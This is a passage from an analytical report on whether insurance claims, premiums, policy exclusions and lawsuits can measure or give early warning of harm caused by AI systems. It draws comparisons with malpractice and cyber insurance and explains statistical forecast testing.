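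That finding is based on claims data, and it is more credible because Allianz sells cover and advice for AI risks and so has little to gain by reporting few losses. But a ranking gives neither the number of AI claims nor the number of policies behind them, so it can't be converted into a frequency. Allianz's other conclusion, that confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg", is a judgment by Michael Daum, the head of its AI claims centre.

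The largest sum in the report is an estimate of what insurers might eventually pay. Allianz is following claims worth millions of euros, including accidents blamed on vehicle safety systems and shareholder suits over statements about AI. According to the press release, such cases could cost the whole insurance industry around $100 million in total, while Hinton understands the report to mean about $100 million each. The estimate combines an alleged failure of an AI system with alleged misstatements by executives, which can happen even when the AI works perfectly.

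Allianz sorts AI losses into four types. In a direct loss, the AI system itself causes the harm, for example by giving bad advice. In a related loss, AI plays a part but the harm comes from something else, such as a misleading company statement. An accelerated loss occurs when criminals use AI to do more damage. A dependency loss starts with something other than AI and gets worse because a business relies on AI. Allianz handled a dependency loss after an outage at a large retailer that used AI for forecasting, stock control and warehouse work. When the platform went down, distribution centres switched to paper and workers picked the wrong products. Daum thinks the reliance on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did.

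An indicator of AI failures should mainly use direct losses, but these are some of the hardest to recognise. Allianz calls D&O insurance one of the most visible areas for AI losses, but that may be largely because those claims are easy to label as AI-related. A shareholder who sues over exaggerated claims about AI has to mention AI in the complaint, while a client who sues an accountant over a wrong tax return does not have to, and may not know that the accountant used AI.

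Fraud figures can also make AI failures look more common than they are. Hinton cites an FBI estimate that AI-related cybercrime cost Americans $893 million in 2025, about nine times the $100 million in the Allianz press release. Much of that money was probably uninsured, and in most of those crimes the AI did what the criminal wanted. According to the press release, an "AI-enhanced" ransomware attack that reaches data theft and encryption can cost up to 1,000 times as much as one contained early. The link to AI seems to be a later addition. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) gave the same multiple a year earlier for ransomware attacks in general.

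An insurer could measure the size of the grey area. In the example above, staff labelled 10 of 5,000 claims as AI claims. The insurer could draw 500 of the other 4,990 at random and ask specialists to read the files. If they found that AI had contributed to 10 of these, or 2 percent, the insurer could estimate that it had missed about 100 claims, with a 95 percent range of roughly 50 to 180. If the specialists couldn't tell in another 40 files, the missed claims could number anywhere from about 100 to 500, before allowing for chance in the sample. By repeating this every year with the same instructions, the insurer could tell whether AI losses were growing or staff were just getting better at spotting them.

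Low losses are also weak evidence of safety when most of the use is recent. Trout and colleagues compare the number of lawsuits over the most advanced AI models with what businesses spend to connect their software to those models. They find that this spending has grown 25-fold since 2023 while the number of suits has roughly tripled, so suits per dollar have fallen to about 12 percent of their 2023 level. The models may have become safer, but many harms from the most recent use will not have led to lawsuits yet.

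### Surveys of the insurance industry

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, had no market-wide claims data on AI, so in 2025 it surveyed its members. It wrote 65 loss scenarios and asked how plausible and how costly each would be. It received 144 responses, 94 percent of them from underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price. Only four scenarios received enough responses to analyse.

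Members considered downtime from an AI malfunction the most plausible of the four scenarios, scoring it 3.42 out of 5, but expected fairly small losses from it. They worried more about the cost of wrong professional advice, which 58 percent thought might reach the policy's full limit. No scenario had more than 19 responses, so at most 11 people held this view. Many respondents found the questions difficult, partly because insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. The survey is useful evidence of what underwriters feared in mid-2025, but it didn't measure how often anything went wrong.

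The association also suggests why AI errors may stay hidden in professional liability claims. Underwriters don't necessarily regard them as a new kind of risk, because a firm that relies on AI for tax calculations is much like one that relies on junior staff. This reasoning is sensible for deciding who should pay, but it gives claims handlers no reason to record whether AI or junior staff made the mistake.

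In Gallagher's 2026 survey, one in five insurance professionals knew of a client with an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, and insurance had fully covered just over half of these, according to *Gallagher Re*. The full survey covered more than 1,200 businesses (Gallagher, 2026), but the one-in-five figure is only for the insurance professionals who took part.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a fifth of businesses had an AI loss. What the figure implies depends on how many clients each professional has. If everyone has n clients, and each client has the same independent chance p of a loss that the professional hears about, then:

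1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.20

If each respondent has 10 clients, p is 2.2 percent a year. It falls to 0.22 percent with 100 clients and to less than 0.05 percent with 500. Two colleagues may also have been thinking of the same client, and each respondent decided what counted as AI-related. The survey is decent evidence that AI losses are reaching insurers, but it can't show how common they are.

Lawyers' professional liability could be the first area where someone can check such impressions, because few other professions have their AI errors published before the victim seeks compensation. Snape (2026) reports in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that underwriters have seen losses rise as law firms adopt AI. Judges name many of the lawyers who file invented citations, so an insurer could look up its own customers in Charlotin's database and count how many later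 faced a claim from a client.

### Why deployers are hard to see

Most businesses that buy liability insurance use AI systems that someone else built, and public records contain little about these businesses. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which such deployers "barely register". As the title indicates, the early record consists largely of deepfakes, where the main culprit is often an anonymous user, and copyright suits, where the defendant is usually a developer.

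Sellers is concerned with who appears in the data, while Gallagher Re and Testudo are concerned with who would have to pay under existing law and insurance. Their report's finding that deployers of other companies' AI tools were "shouldering most of the risk", in the words of Risk & Insurance, therefore only seems to contradict Sellers's. Deployers could bear many losses that never become incidents or lawsuits. If the removals company had paid the $40,000 in response to the lawyer's letter, for example, its loss would not have appeared in the news or on a court docket.

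They could also have had few losses so far. Public records can't show which explanation is right, because neither a privately settled loss nor a loss that never happened appears in them. Claim files can, at least for insured losses above the retention. Insurers that cover thousands of deployers could resolve this disagreement with a random sample of files, which is probably the most valuable use of their records.

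### The anaesthesia closed claims project

American anaesthetists have shown what can be learned from claim files without a complete count. In 1985, when its members were paying very high insurance premiums, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began a study of closed malpractice claims. Practising anaesthetists visited insurers' offices and read the files, which typically included the medical record, staff statements, expert opinions and the amount paid. For each claim, they filled in a standard form, summarised what had happened, and judged whether the care had been adequate and whether better monitoring would have prevented the injury.

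The claims revealed a pattern that no single hospital could have seen. In *Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (1990), Caplan, Posner and colleagues reported that 522 of the first 1,541 claims, or 34 percent, involved breathing problems. In 85 percent of these, the patient died or suffered brain damage. About three-quarters of the breathing claims had one of three causes: inadequate ventilation, a breathing tube placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe, or difficulty inserting the tube. The reviewers thought that better monitoring would have prevented 72 percent of the injuries.

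The files also showed why careful doctors had missed the misplaced tubes. The usual check was to listen to the patient's chest with a stethoscope. In 48 percent of the cases where this check was recorded, it had led someone to conclude wrongly that the tube was in the right place. A reader could discover this weakness from a few dozen files, but not from a count of injuries.

The society strengthened its 1986 monitoring standards over the next few years. From 1990 it required anaesthetists to use a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and from 1991 to confirm the position of a breathing tube by detecting carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. The claims study was one of several influences on these changes, even though its reviewers could not identify the exact cause of the cases in the largest group of breathing claims, inadequate ventilation. AI claims with unclear causes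 could be similarly useful, because reviewers may see that a person checking a model's answer would have caught the mistake even if they cannot work out why the model made it.

It is much harder to show from the same files that the new monitors saved lives. Cheney and colleagues studied 6,894 claims in *Trends in Anesthesia-Related Death and Brain Damage* (2006) and found that the share involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen steadily since 1975. The decline had started well before the monitors arrived and did not seem to speed up afterwards. Breathing problems did cause a smaller share of these severe injuries after 1986, and heart and circulation problems a larger share. This doesn't mean that heart problems became more common, because when one share falls, others have to rise.

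The project's researchers have always acknowledged that they don't know how many anaesthetics doctors gave or how many patients were injured without filing a claim, so they cannot calculate the risk of injury. Claims also take years to close, and they overrepresent severe injuries.

The reviewers' judgment was another weakness, which the researchers tested in an experiment published in 1991. Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists 21 case descriptions, some with the outcome altered. When only the injury was changed, from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that the care was appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. People reviewing AI claims would presumably be just as prone to this bias, and may judge a chatbot's answer more harshly if they know that the user died. The insurer can reduce the problem by having one reviewer classify the answer before learning the outcome.

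### Pooling claims

A single insurer will rarely have enough AI claims to spot a change in their rate. Suppose it has 1,000 policies and expects 3 AI claims a year. If it receives 6, the rate may have doubled, but 6 or more would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time. Ten insurers of the same size would expect 30 claims between them, and 60 would be almost impossible to explain by chance if the claims were independent. They may not be. A report described in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* warns that a single AI failure could cause losses for thousands of policyholders. Pooled data would help in that case too, because each insurer might otherwise treat its share of the claims as bad luck.

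Trout and colleagues propose that insurers adopt common codes for AI losses and pool their claims. The codes need to come first, because nobody could interpret the pooled claims if each insurer defined an AI loss differently. American insurers already share loss data for established kinds of cover, such as home and car insurance. Pooling would also benefit the lead author's employer, a young AI insurer that has few claims of its own and would gain more from the pool than it contributed.

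The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has proposed a federal database of AI incidents. It could include harms caused by uninsured parties and losses below the retention, which an insurers' pool would miss. But companies have good legal reasons not to describe their failures to a public body, whereas they must report a claim to their insurer if they want it paid. Anyone able to match the two sets of records could estimate what each is missing.

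Cyber insurance is the obvious precedent, and its record is mixed. In 2015 a working group convened by the US Department of Homeland Security listed 16 kinds of information that companies could submit anonymously to a shared repository of cyber incidents, but no working repository followed. State regulators began collecting yearly totals of cyber premiums, policies and claims. These totals show the size of the market and its losses but very little about causes. In 2021 seven large insurers founded CyberAcuView to combine some of their data, mainly for the industry's own use.

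Individual insurers did learn from their claims. Allianz Commercial reported that ransomware made up about 60 percent of the value of its large cyber claims in the first half of 2025, and that losses from these attacks had fallen, partly because customers were detecting them earlier. An insurer can track ransomware this way because the attackers reveal the attack when they demand money, whereas nobody announces that a wrong figure in a tax return came from a language model.

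An insurer's file may omit the cause of a cyber loss. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often direct the response to a data breach and discourage investigators from writing a full report, or withhold the report from the insurer, because the victims' lawyers might obtain it. AI companies and their customers have the same incentive. A pool of AI claims could therefore list many losses but few of their causes unless insurers require policyholders, as a condition of cover, to preserve logs and share findings, and the law stops victims' lawyers from using the pooled record.

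### What an AI claim record needs

The fields below would let an analyst make the corrections a count of claims needs. The middle column shows their values for the removals claim, with some details added.

| Field | Removals claim | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the event, discovery, notice to the insurer and closure | March, April and June 2025; October 2026 | Nobody can correct for the reporting lag |
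| Developer, model and version | The model behind the chatbot in March 2025 | Claims about withdrawn systems look current |
| What the system did, and where | Described contract terms to the public with no employee checking | Risky and harmless uses of one model get mixed together |
| AI's role: caused, contributed, made worse, none or unknown | Caused, according to the chat log | Unknown cases disappear into "none" |
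| Type of policy and retention | Professional liability, $25,000 | A higher retention looks like a fall in harm |
| Amounts claimed and paid, with legal costs separate | $60,000 claimed; company paid $25,000 and insurer $15,000; legal costs $12,000 | Expensive lawyers look like severe harm |
| Event number that all insurers share | The same number for every customer misled by this error | One failure counts many times |
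| Exposure | 400,000 chatbot conversations in 2025 | Nobody can calculate a rate |

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* supports the third field. It argues that the loss from an AI agent depends on both what it did and where it did it, so insurers should price each customer's tasks instead of the product. An agent that deletes a test file wastes a few minutes of its user's time, but the same command on a live database can shut down a business.

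Insurers can fill in most of these fields after a claim arrives, but they need to ask every policyholder about exposure, including those that never claim. Otherwise they would know how many conversations the removals company's chatbot had handled, but not how many the trouble-free chatbots at hundreds of other companies had handled. Renewal is the natural time to ask, because insurers already ask about revenue then.

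## Reading premiums, limits and exclusions

At renewal, the insurer must also set a price for the coming year. Underestimating harm will lose the company money, while overestimating it will lose customers to a rival. Underwriters can ask questions that outsiders can't, such as which model a chatbot runs on and whether anyone checks its answers. The price of AI cover could therefore rise before lawsuits do, or even before the harm occurs. But the parts of a premium that don't reflect expected losses can move in the opposite direction to them.

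### What a premium pays for

The Casualty Actuarial Society's formula for a premium can be reduced to expected losses, expenses, and profit. The profit is largely a charge for capital and uncertainty. An insurer needs capital to pay claims in an unusually bad year. The investors who supply it want a return, and they want more when nobody is sure how bad a year could be.

| | First year | Second year |
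|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $50 | $60 |
| Expenses | $20 | $20 |
| Charge for capital and uncertainty | $30 | $15 |
| Premium | $100 | $95 |

In this invented example, competition from new insurers halves the charge for capital, so the premium falls by 5 percent even though expected losses rise by 20 percent. Conversely, if expected losses fell to $40 but nervous investors pushed the charge up to $45, the premium would rise to $105.

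An outsider usually sees only the total premium. Suppose an analyst knows that expenses are $20 and that the second-year charge for capital is between $15 and $30. A premium of $95 then implies expected losses of $45 to $60, which is anything from a 10 percent fall to a 20 percent rise.

### The underwriting cycle

Insurance prices tend to move in long cycles. In a hard market, prices rise quickly, insurers narrow their cover and some stop selling it. In a soft market, insurers compete for customers with low prices and generous terms. According to *Medical Malpractice Insurance* (2003), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, American property and casualty insurance has had such cycles since at least 1926. They averaged about six years until the mid-1970s, but the next lasted ten, and the one after that was still running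 after seventeen. Because the cycles vary so much in length, an analyst can't simply subtract them from a series of prices.

Investment returns are one cause. Insurers invest premiums until claims fall due, so when returns drop, premiums have to make up the difference:

Percentage rise in premiums = (investments ÷ yearly premiums) × fall in return, in percentage points

The 15 largest malpractice insurers held investments worth about 4.5 times their yearly premiums. Their average return fell by about 1.6 percentage points between 2000 and 2002, so premiums would have had to rise by around 7.2 percent even if doctors had injured no more patients than before.

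Reinsurance links the price of one kind of cover to losses from another. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, reinsurers raised their prices generally, including for companies that insured doctors. The effect on doctors was probably small, since one insurer told GAO that a 50 percent rise in its reinsurance rates had added only 2 to 3 percent to its premiums. Insurance Journal's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (2026) reports the broker Marsh's finding that commercial insurance prices worldwide fell by 5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the ninth quarterly fall in a row. Marsh partly credited a quiet US hurricane season for keeping competition strong. A quiet hurricane season could therefore lower the price of AI cover even if the risk of AI failures had not changed.

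### Malpractice premiums around 2002

Between 1999 and 2002, the largest malpractice insurer in Florida raised its premium for general surgeons in Dade County, which includes Miami, by about 75 percent, to $174,300 a year. Minnesota's largest insurer raised its premium for general surgeons by about 2 percent, to $10,140. In the Harrisburg area of Pennsylvania, the premium for obstetricians and gynaecologists rose by 165 percent, while consumer prices rose by 10 percent.

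GAO concluded that losses were the main long-run cause of the increases in malpractice premiums. Claims, including the cost of defending them, made up about 78 percent of the largest insurers' expenses. After inflation, insurers' payments on claims grew 8.2 percent a year from 1998 to 2001, compared with 3.0 percent a year over the previous decade. Lower investment income, more expensive reinsurance and weaker competition also contributed. The St. Paul Companies, which had been the largest or second-largest malpractice insurer in 24 states, stopped selling malpractice insurance in 2002. Departures like this made it easier for the remaining companies to raise prices.

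The premiums therefore contained information about claims, but they were a poor early warning. From 1992 to 1998 they stayed roughly flat while losses generally rose. Florida's largest insurer cut its price for obstetricians and gynaecologists by about 3 percent. Insurers had set aside too much money for claims from the late 1980s, and they boosted their profits in the 1990s by releasing the excess. This and good investment returns let them sell cover for less than the claims would eventually cost. An analyst watching premiums would have seen six years of little change and then a sudden rise, part of which reflected losses that had grown during those six years.

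Insurers' loss estimates were misleading in the same period. Incurred losses, which combine payments with changes in reserves, fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1988 to 1997, while payments rose.

GAO also could not establish whether doctors were injuring more patients. It lacked the data to separate the frequency of claims from their severity in each state. People in the industry suggested explanations including worse care, older and sicker patients, and a greater willingness to sue, any of which could have produced the same premiums.

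### Cyber premiums during and after the ransomware surge

Cyber insurance is a closer parallel to AI cover because the product was young and the threat kept changing. In 2020 and 2021, insurers faced a surge of claims over ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Marsh's *Global commercial insurance rates continue to moderate* (2022) reports that US cyber prices rose by 130 percent in the fourth quarter of 2021 and attributes the rise largely to more frequent and more severe ransomware claims. Over the whole of 2021, premiums at US-based insurers rose by 75 percent while the number of policies fell by 7 percent, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators. The growth therefore came from higher prices rather than new customers.

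The loss ratio for stand-alone cyber policies, which is losses as a share of premiums, was 72.5 percent in 2020 and fell to 65.4 percent in 2021, according to S&P Global. Prices therefore rose fastest about a year after losses had peaked relative to premiums. Ransomware attacks decreased in 2022, as *US Cyber-Insurance Market Saw Dramatic Premium Growth in 2022* notes, but total premiums still grew by half.

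The table extends the comparison to 2025. It combines premiums and policy counts from NAIC with loss ratios from AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers. The 2020 and 2023 ratios appear in Risk & Insurance's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Slows, Adapts in 2023*, and all the 2025 data appear in Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). Multiplying premiums by the loss ratio gives a rough estimate of losses.

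| US cyber insurance | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $2.75 billion | $7.25 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Loss ratio | 66.9% | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| Estimated losses | $1.8 billion | $3.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Policies | 4.0 million | 4.4 million | 4.7 million |
| Average premium | $690 | $1,660 | $1,600 |
| Estimated losses per policy | $460 | $690 | $850 |

Between 2020 and 2023 the average cyber insurance premium rose by about 140 percent, while losses per policy rose by about 50 percent. Over the next two years the average premium fell slightly, but losses per policy rose by almost a quarter. Someone who used premiums to measure cyber harm would have greatly overestimated the first increase in losses and missed the second.

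The averages are imperfect because they combine very different products. In 2025 a primary cyber policy cost $2,287 on average and a cyber add-on to another policy cost $151, so a shift toward add-ons would lower the average even if no insurer changed its prices. But prices did fall, and *Best's Market Segment Report*, from AM Best, attributes the 2024 drop in total premiums more to pricing than to any change in the amount of risk insured. NAIC counted almost 40 percent more claims that year.

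Explanations for the price cuts also conflict. AM Best credited competition, better security and less frequent claims, according to Carrier Management (2024). But it also reported that ransomware had pushed up policyholders' claims for their own losses by 50 percent in 2023. It thought these claims had become cheaper, partly because more than 70 percent of victims refused to pay the ransom. Cheaper claims could justify a lower price even if attacks had not become less common.

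A price cut raises an insurer's loss ratio even if losses stay the same. An insurer that pays $50 in losses on $100 of premiums has a loss ratio of 50 percent. If it cuts prices by 6 percent and losses don't change, the ratio rises to about 53 percent. In Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), AM Best warns that insurers will struggle to bring the ratio down while prices keep falling. Lower prices don't fully explain the rise in 2025, though, because third-party claims also rose by 30 percent.

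### The generative AI exclusions

In AI insurance, changes in policy wording are easier to follow than changes in price. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO has offered these insurers since January 2026.

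| Form | Losses it removes from cover if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or completed work |

The words "arising out of" make the exclusions broad enough for an insurer to contest a claim in which AI played only a small part, such as a single estimate on a building job.

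Nobody has published a reliable count of the insurers that use these forms. The best available figure comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. It reviewed state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them already in force, according to Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026). There had been none in mid-2025.

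These figures count filing records, not insurers or policies. If each company, form and state produces a separate record, an insurance group with four companies that filed three forms in 49 states and the District of Columbia would produce 600 records. Seven such groups could account for the total. A filing in force allows the insurer to use the wording, but the insurer may not have added it to any policy. Insurance Business' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) mistakenly refers to policies in its headline, since its figure of 2,369 counts filing records.

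According to the same article, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had taken the first step by April 2026, filing ISO's forms or their own equivalents. But in July Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expected that to become clear as policies came up for renewal.

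### Specialist AI policies

Some insurers now sell the cover that others are removing. Testudo, a start-up backed by Lloyd's, launched a policy for companies whose generative AI causes harm. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour, based on the customer's business, what it uses AI for and which company supplies the model. Testudo also scans American lawsuits to see where liability is coming from. If those lawsuits influence its prices, a rise in its premiums and a rise in lawsuits are not independent warnings.

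Munich Re, a German reinsurer, and Armilla, a Canadian company that works with Lloyd's insurers, have offered cover linked to how well an AI system performs. Suppose a policy pays if a chatbot's error rate rises above an agreed 5 percent. A bad update that raises the rate to 8 percent could trigger a payment before any customer complains, whereas a liability policy pays only after someone makes a claim against the policyholder. Payments under the performance policy would therefore measure failure more directly, but they would not reflect harm caused by a system that stayed within its agreed error rate.

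Other companies joined the market in late 2026. In September, Beazley added cover for businesses' own use of AI to its cyber insurance (Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026)). In November, Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026)). More sellers could push prices down even if the risk is growing, as happened with cyber insurance.

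Outsiders will probably find it hard to track the price of AI cover. Admitted insurers, which hold a state licence for a product, usually have to file their wording and often their rates. Surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks, mostly do not. In August 2026 Trades Coverage found no admitted product that replaced the cover that the ISO exclusions removed. A researcher can therefore read an exclusion in a public filing but may find no public price for a policy that restores that cover.

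### Why insurers exclude AI

An exclusion would be a useful warning if insurers adopted it because they were paying for more AI harm. Lewin-Smith provides some evidence for this explanation, saying that traditional underwriters are becoming concerned as they pay claims for a risk they had covered silently and don't really understand. But he sells an alternative to traditional cover, and Allianz's claims data, in which AI is not a leading cause of loss, are evidence against the explanation. Someone with access to claim files could test it by checking whether the insurers with the most AI claims adopted exclusions first.

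Fear of correlated losses is a better-supported explanation. Lyons (2026) argues in *Arising Out of AI?* that AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims. His example is an AI inspection system that passes a whole run of defective products. The ISO exclusions might not apply to that system, because it doesn't obviously generate content, but the same reasoning holds for a chatbot that many companies use.

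Insurance can be much more expensive when customers' losses happen together, even if the expected harm is the same. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. Expected losses are $1,000 per policy. If the losses are independent, more than 20 claims in a year would happen less than once in 500 years, so $2 million would almost always cover them. But if all the customers rely on the same model and fail together, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. If investors want 5 percent a year on the money at risk, that adds $100 to the price of each policy when losses are independent and $5,000 when they happen together. Before expenses, the price rises from $1,100 to $6,000. Few customers would pay that, so the insurer may prefer to exclude the risk.

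Insurers also exclude AI because they have little data to price it, which is closest to the reason Verisk gives. Verisk described the forms as a way to "generally exclude this emerging exposure", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Lam said the technology creates exposures nobody had contemplated, and that without exclusions underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews quotes Thomas Bentz, a lawyer, who says insurers need to see claims arrive over time before they can decide what a policy should cover.

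Imitation probably explains much of the timing. Insurers began filing the exclusions one month after ISO published its forms in July 2025, and monthly filings peaked at 413 by February 2026. AI losses are unlikely to have become intolerable at so many companies within the same few months, but all of them gained access to ready-made wording at once. McMullin called the forms "the spark of this AI exclusion boom". Insurers also file exclusions routinely. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that 38 percent of the more than 40,000 forms filed between January and late April 2026, apparently on all subjects, were exclusions.

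The number of exclusions is therefore weak evidence about how much harm AI is causing. A narrower exclusion would be more informative. If an insurer had covered customer-service chatbots by name for three years and then excluded only those, while still covering coding tools, the claims it had received would be a likely reason. McMullin expects some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them, because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive to businesses that use AI everywhere. Dropping an exclusion can therefore be informative too, though the insurer may have learned how to price the risk or may just want the customers.

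### How to read a price

A useful price series tracks the same purchase every year. Each January, an analyst could ask a broker what six insurers would charge a removals company with $5 million in revenue and a customer-service chatbot for $1 million of AI liability cover with a $25,000 retention. The policy wording also has to stay the same, because a new exclusion changes what the price covers.

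A higher retention can hide a price rise. If an insurer keeps the premium level but doubles the retention to $50,000, it would pay nothing toward the $40,000 settlement in the furniture case, instead of $15,000. A lower limit can also hide a price rise. Suppose an insurer charged $20,000 for $10 million of cover last year and now offers only $5 million for $15,000. The premium has fallen by 25 percent, but the price per million has risen from $2,000 to $3,000. The price per million is also an imperfect measure, because small losses are more common than large ones and the first million of cover usually costs the most. The analyst should ask for the same limit each year and separately record the highest limit on offer.

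Premium comparisons have to follow the same buyers because price trends can differ between groups of customers. NAIC dates the first fall in US cyber prices to the fourth quarter of 2024, but AM Best counts eight consecutive cuts by early 2026, which implies that prices began falling in the second quarter of 2024.

Refusals belong in the record too, as these invented quotes for the removals company show.

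| Insurer | January 2027 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| B | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $12,000 | $11,000 |
| D | $18,000 | Refused |
| E | $20,000 | Refused |
| F | Refused | Refused |

The average quote falls by 30 percent, from $14,200 to $10,000. Most of that drop occurs because the two most expensive insurers, D and E, stopped quoting. The three that quoted in both years cut their prices by only about 9 percent. Half of the insurers now refuse the business, up from one in six. D and E may have seen something alarming in their claims, or a reinsurer may have stopped backing them, so the analyst should ask the broker what reason they gave.

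The last step is to compare prices with what insurers pay out. Payments appear later than reserves but depend less on how optimistic the insurer is. The analyst should compare policies of the same age, such as by looking at payments made within two years of sale on policies sold in 2027 and in 2028. If the price rises by a fifth and payments per policy later rise by a similar amount, the underwriters probably anticipated the harm. If payments stay level for several years, the price increase was more likely a charge for uncertainty, although some claims on those policies may still be to come.

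## Testing whether the data give advance warning

A rise in lawsuits shortly before a rise in harm is easy to mistake for a warning. If harm has been growing by a tenth every quarter, anyone can predict next quarter's rise without looking at a single lawsuit. A series of lawsuits, claims or premiums gives advance warning only if it improves on a forecast made from the harm's own past. The economist Clive Granger proposed a standard version of this test in 1969. It compares two equations:

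Harm next quarter = a + b × harm this quarter

Harm next quarter = a + b × harm this quarter + c × lawsuits this quarter

The analyst estimates a, b and c from the data. If the second equation predicts clearly better, the lawsuits contain information that the harm's history lacks.

Testing whether lawsuits give advance warning of harm requires a measure of harm that is independent of them. The AI Incident Database would be a poor choice for chatbots and self-harm. Atherton explains that its editors drew on families' legal complaints for some of the entries they added in autumn 2025, so lawsuits would predict those entries very well. For self-driving cars, California's mandatory collision reports are a much better measure, and press reports hardly predicted them. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be a quarterly outside review of randomly chosen conversations, which developers would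 have to allow.

### Training and held-out periods

An analyst who tries enough equations and time lags will eventually find one that fits past data. The usual safeguard is to choose the equation using data from an earlier period, called the training period, and then test it unchanged on data from a later one, called the held-out period. In this invented example, the analyst chose both equations using data up to the end of 2025.

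| Quarter of 2026 | Actual harms | Forecast from past harms | Error | Forecast with lawsuits added | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 48 | 2 | 51 | 1 |
| Second | 54 | 50 | 4 | 55 | 1 |
| Third | 70 | 54 | 16 | 64 | 6 |
| Fourth | 72 | 70 | 2 | 75 | 3 |

Adding lawsuits cuts the average error from 6 to 2.75. But the third quarter accounts for 10 of the total reduction of 13, so a single lucky forecast could explain most of the improvement.

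Each forecast must also use the data as they stood on the forecast date. For example, the number of pre-2026 cases in Charlotin's list of invented citations has since grown by about a third. A test that used the later total would give the forecaster information that nobody had at the time.

Several published counts of AI lawsuits cover only about five years, which is too short for this test. Five yearly totals give four year-to-year changes, and guessing by coin flip would get the direction of all four right one time in 16. If an analyst tried ten unrelated series, there would be a 48 percent chance that at least one matched all four. The second equation is even less useful because it estimates three numbers from only four pairs of years, so it will fit almost any data.

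Monthly data help, although 60 months contain less information than 60 independent observations because neighbouring months tend to be alike. Comparing growth rates is also safer than comparing totals, because lawsuits, users and AI companies' revenue have all risen steeply, so any of them will appear to predict the others.

### Scoring probability forecasts

Many useful forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that harm will rise next quarter. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far each forecast was from what happened:

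Score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

The average score means little until it is compared with the score of a forecaster who knows only how often the event usually happens. If harm rose in 6 of the last 20 quarters, a forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have averaged 0.21. An analyst who based forecasts on lawsuits and averaged 0.168 would have done 20 percent better.

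The Brier score is a poor way to judge forecasts of very rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens once in 100 years. A forecaster who rules it out every year averages 0.0100, and one who correctly gives it a 1 percent chance every year averages 0.0099. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates them sharply because the first forecaster gets an infinite penalty when the catastrophe happens.

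### Predictions already on record

People in the AI litigation business have made predictions, though most are too vague to score. *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025), by the insurance company Armilla, describes the company's database of AI lawsuits as an "early warning system" and predicts that cases about hallucinations or misrepresentations will grow significantly. It also acknowledges that courts judge models that companies deployed years earlier. The database had added only 14 filings in 2025 by mid-October, a number so small that it could easily have been 10 or 18 by chance.

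Plaintiffs' lawyers told a California judge at a July 2026 hearing that the number of suits over self-harm linked to ChatGPT could soon double (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

| Prediction | Made by | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| New AI suits will more than double in 2026 | J.S. Held, 2026 | Yes, in January 2027. The firm would need to count more than 168 |
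| ChatGPT self-harm suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more | Plaintiffs' lawyers, reported by Swift | Only after someone adds a deadline |
| Cases about hallucinations or misrepresentations, 5 percent of those studied, will grow significantly in the near future | Armilla | Only with a deadline and a threshold |
| AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 | Trout and colleagues | Partly. They make it conditional on the industry working together |

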